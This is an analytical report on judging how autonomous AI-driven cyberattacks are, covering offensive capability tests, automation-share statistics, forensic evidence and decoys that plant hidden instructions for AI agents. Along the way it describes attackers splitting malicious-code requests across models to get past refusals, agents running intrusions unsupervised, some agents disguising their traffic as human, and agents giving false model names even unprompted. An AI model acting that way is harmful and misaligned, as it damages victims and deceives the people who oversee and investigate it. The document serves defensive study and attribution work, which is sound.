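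Zero Energy ran automated protection on its computers, but no human or AI team watched for intruders and responded to them. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

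Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that assessments probably now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Tests with a live security team are hard to build. According to the paper, they also cost much more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. A model that beats one company's team might fail against a better one.

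Other tests give some idea of how models cope with defences. *AgentCyberRange*, published in June 2026, used networks with protective software and found AI systems "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". Their results varied a great deal between runs, and they left warning signals. The finding about reliability already looks dated after 23 successes in 23 completed runs on Zero Energy, but the one about warning signals may still hold. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report on tests done with OpenAI's cooperation, the security company Irregular scored Astra at 52 per cent on evasion, against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success in multi-stage attack scenarios rose much more over the same tests, from 27 to 59 per cent.

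### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

In September 2026, the American government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton published test results for 18 American and Chinese models. It concluded that a leading model could go from initial access to full control of a network "without human direction", according to ExecutiveBiz. The company called this a shift from AI-assisted hacking to autonomous cyber operations.

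The claim rests on the Kill Chain Attainment Score, one half of Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index. The score measures how far a model gets through an intrusion by itself, up to full administrative control of the network. Booz Allen lists seven stages: reconnaissance, initial access, foothold, credential access, privilege escalation, lateral movement and the final objective. Each model attacks from a computer it controls, with no additional scaffold. Booz Allen tests each model with and without login details and checks the model's reported results against network traffic and security logs.

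The other half of the index measures whether a model can find flaws in software without seeing the source code. The index is the average of the two scores, so a model's overall rank doesn't show how far it got in an attack. A model can also rank low because it refused to attack. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused the attack requests, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have carried out an intrusion.

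By 28 October the index covered 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 in first place. Opus 5 gained full control of the network in every attempt, but the highest score for any American model was 86. If the scale runs to 100, the score must depend on more than whether a model gains full control.

Booz Allen released its report together with a product, Vellox Labs Guile, which plants false signals in a network to mislead AI attackers. The company therefore has a commercial reason to present autonomous attacks as both dangerous and beatable. Its claim about intrusion is believable because AISI, which doesn't sell such products, later found much the same ability on Zero Energy. The company also says that its countermeasures cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95 per cent in its own tests, but that figure has no comparable support.

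The phrase "without human direction" needs qualifying, because Booz Allen's staff told the models to attack and gave them a target network.

### What people still supply

In all these tests, people set the objective and choose the target, and they often supply more than that. The table includes FrontierCyber, Irregular's set of challenges on real products such as phones and databases. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes these challenges.

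| Test | What else people supply | Defences | A leading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Simple scaffold, hacking tools, access to the network | No defenders or defensive tools | Newer Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy | Computer with hacking tools, more internal access than intended | Automated protection, no security team | GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 runs |
| Cyber Weapon Index | Computer to attack from, login details in some tests | Sensors that record the attack | Claude Opus 5 took control in every attempt |
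| FrontierCyber | A place to start | The products' own defences | GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges |

The model fills three of the five roles (planning, executing and checking), as does the unattended agent run by the wholesaler's attackers. A completed run on Zero Energy would therefore be a fully autonomous attack if the network belonged to a real company that hadn't agreed to it. None of these tests measures how well a model chooses its victims, a task Symantec's agent was supposed to do.

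### Ability and use

An attacker may choose to supervise a model that can run an intrusion alone. The operators in the GTG-1002 campaign approved break-ins, and the operator in Mexico interrupted Claude whenever it went off course. Attackers who want particular documents or fear detection have good reasons to keep control. An attacker can also leave a weak model unsupervised, in which case the attempt is fully autonomous and probably fails.

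Test conditions also differ from those an attacker faces. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure their full ability. It points out that an attacker would have to deal with safeguards and monitoring, obtain initial access and avoid or outpace the victim's security team. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests when testers tried to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

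Safeguards do little to stop someone who downloads an open-weight model, because anyone can copy, run and change its files. In July AISI found that GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model it had tested, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. Haigh expects open models with abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027. Attackers who use them will still need to break into their targets and get past the defenders.

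Tests can make a claim about a real attack more or less plausible if the tests and the attack date from the same period. No publicly released model had completed The Last Ones before April 2026, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. GTG-1002 was active in September 2025, so it would have been surprising if its model had carried out entire intrusions alone, although its scaffold was more elaborate than AISI's. The same claim would be much easier to believe about an attack in December 2026, but investigators would still need evidence of what the operators did.

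### Human help as a safety threshold

AI companies use tests like these to decide how strong a model's safeguards must be. OpenAI's rules for this, its Preparedness Framework, make the absence of human help part of the definition of its Critical level for cybersecurity, which is above High. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
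- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when it has "only a high level desired goal".

A hardened system is one whose owners have strengthened its defences. A model could meet the first condition without attacking anyone, by building exploits in a laboratory. The second condition resembles the wholesaler case, in which the attackers left their agent alone overnight, but it involves a much better protected victim and a new method.

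Whether a model needs human help matters partly because skilled hackers are scarce. If a model can do without them, the number of serious attacks depends much more on computing power. OpenAI also wants to guard against a model that takes harmful actions without a malicious user. Such a model has no operator to help it when it gets stuck, so the danger depends on what it can do alone.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. On 1 September it assigned Astra to that level, the first time it had given a model that rating, citing automated benchmarks and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI feared that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another set from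 20 newer flaws in V8, a browser component. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and exploited two unreported flaws. In the expert-led assessments, it built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

OpenAI doesn't say which condition Astra met, but all the detailed evidence in that announcement concerns the first, finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI's summary resembles that condition but is looser. It says that "with the right tools and access", Astra can do this work "without a person guiding each step". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI research vice-president, using the same words about each step. A model that gets advice at every tenth step also works without a person guiding each one, but it doesn't work "without human intervention". OpenAI doesn't explain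 whether the experts only set the tasks and checked the results or also steered the model.

Irregular's results fit the designation less well. Astra solved none of FrontierCyber's hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", but OpenAI's experts reported a complete attack on a hardened browser. Both reports can be right, because the two companies give no common standard for how much protection makes a target hardened.

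Zero Energy later provided evidence for the second condition, since the models had only an objective and a hardened network. According to CursDeGuvernare, AISI thinks the models' behaviour supports OpenAI's assessment. That support is weaker because the models had an unintended head start and there was no security team.

A threshold that requires a model to work without human help can also miss dangerous models. A model that needs one sentence of advice every few hours would not meet a "without human intervention" threshold, yet one person could use it to run many intrusions at once. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, but it thinks a person steering the agent could improve the results, according to Help Net Security.

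## What an automation percentage measures and who can check it

People who report real attacks often describe AI's role as a percentage, such as Anthropic's "80 to 90 per cent" for the GTG-1002 campaign. This is an *automation share*, the units of work credited to AI divided by all the units of work in the attack. A unit can be a command, a decision, an hour or anything else countable, and the percentage depends largely on which unit is used.

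### One campaign, several percentages

Suppose the group that attacked the dental wholesaler uses the same agent against several more companies, and investigators later obtain a complete record of the campaign. The record contains 1,000 commands, of which the agent issued 880 and members of the group typed 120.

The investigators also find 20 consequential decisions, meaning ones that could have changed the victims, the stolen data or whether the attack continued. The agent made 12 of them and people made eight. The agent ran for 20 hours, and people worked for 40, mostly building the scaffold and reading results.

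| What the investigators count | AI | People | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 880 | 120 | 88% |
| Consequential decisions | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Working hours | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Commands plus 9,000 automatic scan requests | 9,880 | 120 | 98.8% |
| Commands plus 300 human commands missing from the log | 880 | 420 | 67.7% |

The figures of 88, 60 and 33 per cent are all correct, so a company can truthfully publish 88 to warn people about autonomous attacks or 33 to reassure its customers.

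The 9,000 scan requests come from an ordinary scanning program that the agent started with one command. Counting each request as AI work raises AI's share to 98.8 per cent, although the agent made no further choices. If a member of the group had started the same scan and the investigators had credited its requests to people, AI's share would be 880 out of 10,000, or 8.8 per cent.

Missing records can change the result just as much. Suppose the investigators have only the AI company's log, and the group typed another 300 commands that the company couldn't see. AI's true share would then be 880 out of 1,300, or 67.7 per cent. With 760 unseen human commands, it would fall to half. But if the 300 unseen commands came from a second company's model, AI's share would be 1,180 out of 1,300, or 90.8 per cent.

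Some work can't be credited clearly to either the AI or the person. If the agent wrote 880 of 1,000 commands and a person pasted in 200 of those, AI wrote 88 per cent of the commands but ran 68 per cent. A percentage based on hours also depends on how the hours are counted. If a person worked for 40 hours and the agent did in 20 hours what would have taken a person 160, AI did 80 per cent of the work measured in human labour, but 33 per cent measured by the clock.

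Even people who know that a percentage is undefined may repeat it. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, object in a footnote that Anthropic never explained how it measured its figure of 80 to 90 per cent. Their executive summary repeats the figure without that caveat.

### Alternatives to a single percentage

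Dividing the agent's commands by the number of human prompts gives a rough idea of how often people stepped in. If the group typed 22 prompts, the agent issued an average of 40 commands per prompt. In the Mexican intrusions the average was 4.9, so the operator there prompted the agent much more often relative to the number of commands. Automatic requests can inflate this ratio too.

Very different campaigns can also have the same average of 40 commands per prompt. The agent might have issued 40 commands after every prompt, or 20 after each of 21 prompts and 460 after the other one. The *longest unassisted run*, the longest stretch of work between two human interventions, is 40 commands in the first campaign and 460 in the second.

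Investigators who report an agent's longest unbroken run of commands should say what ends a run. A person clicking "yes" to approve a step should end it, because approval is a decision even though it adds no command to the log. Investigators should also say what the agent achieved, since 460 commands could be a break-in or the same failed login repeated.

The most informative alternative is a list of the human decisions, with the time and consequence of each. In the invented campaign, such a list might include these four:

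- Before launch, the group named three companies, and all three became victims.
- On the second day, a member stopped the agent from entering a delivery company's system, so a fourth company escaped.
- That evening, the same member approved copying the wholesaler's records, and the data left the network.
- On the third day, the group abandoned one network after an alarm went off.

This description is much more useful than "AI made 60 per cent of the decisions" because it shows that people controlled which companies were harmed and that a defender's alarm led a person to give up.

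The classification depends on when people made their eight decisions. They made three after launch, so the campaign was a hybrid attack. If they had made all eight before launch, it would have been fully autonomous, even though AI's share of the decisions would still have been 60 per cent.

### What each kind of evidence shows

The investigators in the example had a complete record. Real investigators usually have one or two of the following.

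| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI company's logs | Prompts, replies, refusals, use of tools, and the time of each | Work done by hand, with another company's model or on the attackers' own machines |
| Victim's logs and disks | Commands that arrived, files that changed, order and timing | Prompts and approvals on the attackers' side |
| Servers and code recovered from attackers | Conversations, stored prompts, the scaffold and its approval settings | Other machines, deleted files, and sometimes whether the software ever ran as designed |
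| Network timing | Replies too fast for typing, long pauses, working hours | Whether a script or a model acted, and quick human approvals |
| Decoys | Whether a visitor reacts to text as a language model would | Attacks on other targets, and decisions the operator made elsewhere |

AI companies' logs are usually the best evidence of who decided what, because they can contain both the human's instructions and the model's responses. They are less useful when attackers divide the work between models from different companies, because each company would see only the part sent to its own model. In an experiment cited by Mittelsteadt and colleagues, researchers trying to get malicious code from Llama 70B and Claude 3 Opus succeeded 43 per cent of the time when they split the task between the models, compared with 3 per cent when they used either model alone.

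Companies also have to look for autonomy in their logs before they can report it. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic is developing ways to detect when an AI runs for a long time without human input or chooses to change direction. If these methods work, the company could report such behavior routinely instead of reconstructing it after a major incident.

Recovered servers can reveal more than a company's logs because they may hold conversations with several models. But investigators often get them because an attacker was careless, as with the logs from Mexico and the server that held exploit_agent. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) mentions another case, where Unit 42 identified an attacker's model and scaffold from session logs and settings that the attacker had exposed by mistake. Careful attackers may supervise their agents differently, so findings from these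 cases may not apply to them.

Combining the victim's records with the AI company's can fill some of the gaps. Suppose the wholesaler's server recorded 1,300 commands and the AI company's log accounts for only 1,000 of them. The other 300 came from a person or another model. Investigators still wouldn't know which, but they could report a range of about 68 to 91 per cent instead of a misleadingly exact 88. The victim and the AI company would first have to share their records and agree on what counts as one command.

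### What timing can prove

A machine can react faster than a person can read and type, so quick reactions are evidence that nobody typed the commands. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig disclosed an intrusion known as JADEPUFFER. According to Fidelis Security, another security company, Sysdig assessed it as the first fully documented ransomware attack that an AI agent ran from break-in to extortion without an operator issuing commands. At one point the attacker went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds.

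Fixing an error in 31 seconds is good evidence of an agent only if nobody could have prepared for that error. Few people could read an error, work out its cause and write a new solution that quickly, but someone who had seen the error before could paste in a ready answer, and a script with a prepared fallback could be even faster. This evidence covers only half a minute of the attack. To show that the whole attack was fully autonomous, Sysdig would also have to rule out human decisions in the longer gaps.

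Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026) notes that one such claim comes from a single vendor's report and is partly unconfirmed. Two months after Sysdig's disclosure, Google wrote that it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline. Sysdig and Google may have had different evidence or meant different things by "fully autonomous".

Speed is better at ruling out typing than at ruling out approval, since a person can click "yes" in a second or two.

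*aCAPTCHA* (2026) tests whether a visitor is an AI agent by giving it 15 seconds to pass. Agents took a median of 7.1 seconds over 47 rounds. A person would need at least 148 seconds by the paper's calculation, but the human times were simulated, not measured. The test is meant for agents that want to prove what they are, which an intruder has no reason to do. A person could also have an agent pass the test and then take over.

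Pauses are harder to interpret than speed. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that an agent that stops at decision points is more likely to have a person reviewing its work. This is a reasonable clue, but a slow model or a limit on requests can cause the same pause. Attackers can also slow an agent down to make it look human. In a study of 30 ordinary web-using agents cited by Mittelsteadt and colleagues, six tried to make their traffic look like a person's.

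### Decoys that test for a language model

Decoys can test visitors as well as watch them. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes an early example run by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers took a standard decoy server with a remote login and hid instructions for language models in the text that visitors receive, such as the welcome message. The instructions were to do something pointless, like running a made-up command.

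Ordinary attack programs ignore such text because they can't understand it. A person can understand it but needs several seconds to read and reply. In tests before the launch, agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds. Reworr and Volkov therefore counted a visitor as a potential agent if it followed the instructions, and as a confirmed agent if it also responded quickly. They needed both criteria because most ordinary attack programs also responded in under 1.7 seconds.

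Over about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts and eight potential agents, or about one per million attempts. One of the eight followed the hidden instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person.

By early 2026, the totals had risen to more than 21 million attempts and 14 potential agents, three of them confirmed, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues. The roughly 13 million new attempts included six new potential agents, or about one per two million. The rate had fallen by about half while agents became much more capable.

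This doesn't show that attackers were using fewer agents. Newer models are better at ignoring hidden instructions, so the decoys may have missed more agents. Pasquini and colleagues, whose team includes Reworr, now call the method generally unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5 and say it alerts the agent to the trap. The decoys also imitated an ordinary login service, which mostly attracts mass scanning. An attacker who has paid for a good agent may prefer more valuable targets.

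The comparison with 21 million attempts has the same problem as the 9,000 scan requests. One simple program can make thousands of attempts a day, so the rate is weak evidence of the share of attackers who use agents.

Pasquini and colleagues' newer decoys require visitors to reveal information before they get access to what the decoy offers. For example, a decoy offers passwords for a power company's equipment, but the visitor must first state which AI model it is and briefly justify the request in writing. An agent seeking the passwords usually complies. The decoy can also delay a reply to measure how long the scaffold waits before timing out, which varies between scaffolds.

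The researchers launched agents built on 15 models against these decoys. They identified the right model in 90 to 92 per cent of runs by using the stated name where it seemed valid and the writing style otherwise. Using writing style alone, they were right about half the time, compared with one time in 15 for random guessing. In a separate experiment with four scaffolds, they identified the right scaffold in 92 per cent of runs.

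Agents often gave false names even when nobody had told them to. Thirteen of the 15 models claimed at some point to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model that was not in the experiment. A company that found this name in its server logs could easily blame the wrong model or the wrong AI company.

The researchers told six agents to give a false name, and the agents did so in 92 per cent of runs. Accuracy based on the stated name fell from 95 to 8 per cent. The combined method also failed, because it accepts any plausible name. Accuracy based on writing style fell only from 81 to 77 per cent, so style is better evidence when an attacker expects the test.

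These decoys identify the software but not how autonomously it was operating. The same model in the same scaffold would write the same sort of note whether its operator had approved the last step or was not supervising it at all. Decoys can also fail to show what an agent would have done to a real target. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Symantec's decoy captured an agent's full instructions but did not execute the agent's tools.

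An agent may also recognise a decoy and leave. Pasquini and colleagues cite a hacking agent that identified open-source decoys in 97 per cent of cases when its instructions included clues, and in 19 per cent without them. Any count based on decoys would miss attackers who include such clues.

### Reasons to withhold evidence, and reasons to shade it

Logs of an attack can contain victims' passwords, stolen records and the names of staff. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public databases of AI incidents usually lack an agent's written reasoning because companies report voluntarily and the material may be sensitive. Yet this reasoning may be the best evidence of why the agent took a particular step.

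Publishing too early can harm an investigation. In his SC Media commentary on GTG-1002, Mike Bell suggested several legitimate reasons for Anthropic's two-month wait, including coordination with victims, police work and making sure the threat was contained.

Published details can also help attackers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that attackers' agents may read public alerts and change tactics. Pasquini and colleagues call deception a "depreciating asset" because each trap loses value once people know about it. They still published their code and a system that designs new traps, which suggests that they thought the research was worth that loss.

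These are good reasons to withhold raw logs, at least for a time, but not to withhold the unit of measurement. A company can say that it counted commands and left out automatic scans without identifying a victim or telling attackers anything useful. It can usually publish the totals, the number of human prompts and the length of the longest run just as safely.

AI companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate the percentage. A high figure can help a company commercially, as critics of Anthropic's report pointed out, but it also suggests that the company's safeguards failed, which could hurt it in a lawsuit or with regulators. A company might therefore emphasize the model's independence when describing its capabilities, but point to the human operator's role when asked who is to blame for an attack.

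Security vendors have an incentive to overstate how autonomous an attack was. A "first autonomous attack" attracts far more attention than another attack with some AI-written scripts, and many vendors sell a defence against it. Victims may also welcome the claim, since a breach by an advanced AI is easier to excuse than one through an old password. These incentives don't make any particular figure false, but whoever chooses what the percentage counts shouldn't be the only one able to check it.

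### What a checkable claim would publish

For the invented campaign, the investigators could make their claim checkable with half a page of information. The entries below assume the investigators have the AI company's log and the list of commands from the victims' servers.

| What to publish | Entry for the invented campaign |
|---|---|
| Start and end | From the first scan of a victim to the last theft; building the scaffold and negotiating the ransom not included |
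| Unit and totals | 880 of 1,000 logged commands; automatic scan requests not included |
| Human input | 22 prompts and eight consequential decisions, with times and consequences |
| Longest unassisted run | 460 commands, ending in the theft of one company's records |
| Software | Exact model version, and which steps the scaffold fixed in advance |
| Missing evidence | 300 commands of unknown origin, which put AI's share between 68 and 91 per cent |
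| Outside check | Who examined the logs, what they could see and who paid them |

The start and end points matter because people do much of their work before and after the intrusion. For example, the eight human decisions include choosing victims before launch, but the 1,000 commands don't include the work of building the scaffold. The investigators should state this omission, or readers may take 88 per cent as AI's share of the whole crime.

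An auditor could pick 100 of the 1,000 logged commands at random and check who or what issued each one. If the true share is 88 per cent, the sample should usually give a result between about 82 and 94 per cent, which is precise enough to distinguish 88 per cent from 60. The auditor could also read all 22 prompts in an afternoon, and would learn more about human control from them than from the sample. Neither check would reveal commands that were never logged, so the auditor would still need the victims' records.

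Existing proposals cover parts of this. Mittelsteadt and colleagues complain that current reports of attacks by agents often give only a product name, such as "Gemini" or "Claude Code", and can appear long after the attack. They want industry groups or standards bodies to draw up a common standard for public alerts about these attacks. Each alert would name the exact model version, describe the scaffold and state the degree of automation, using a shared definition of that term. This would be a clear improvement, but the standard's writers would still have to choose a unit for measuring automation. If they required only a percentage of commands, figures would be easier to compare but not much more informative.

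*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends describing an incident as a trajectory, the series of steps that led to the harm. The incident report would include the agent's "effective autonomy", which corresponds to autonomy in operation rather than by design. The paper also calls for tamper-resistant records of changes in the agent's memory and for keeping logs for at least six months, but it describes collecting and storing all this efficiently as an unsolved research problem.

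Keeping logs for six months may not be enough. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argued that logs may need to be kept long after the agent is gone, because some harm appears late. A company that discovers a break-in after a year could find that the AI company has deleted the only record of the prompts. The drawback of longer storage is that it also keeps the conversations of users who did nothing wrong.

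Ezell and colleagues suggest a sensible way to handle the privacy problem, which is to separate what an incident report should include from what developers should keep and show to investigators on request. After an attack, the public could get the half-page of totals and decisions, while an auditor could see the logs under a duty of confidentiality. They designed the scheme for agent incidents in general, and it works best when the company that runs the agent cooperates.

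OpenAI did something close to this after the Hugging Face attack, when it let researchers from METR and Redwood read its agents' transcripts. The public could compare two accounts of the agents' goals. But OpenAI set the terms of the review, so an independent auditor would need more control than those researchers had. A regulator could set the terms before any company knew whether the findings would embarrass it.

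If an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private machine, none of these arrangements would produce a provider's log. Investigators would depend on the victim's records and any server they managed to seize. If this evidence shows what happened but not whether a person or the model decided it, they can still describe the attack in detail but shouldn't assign it an automation percentage.
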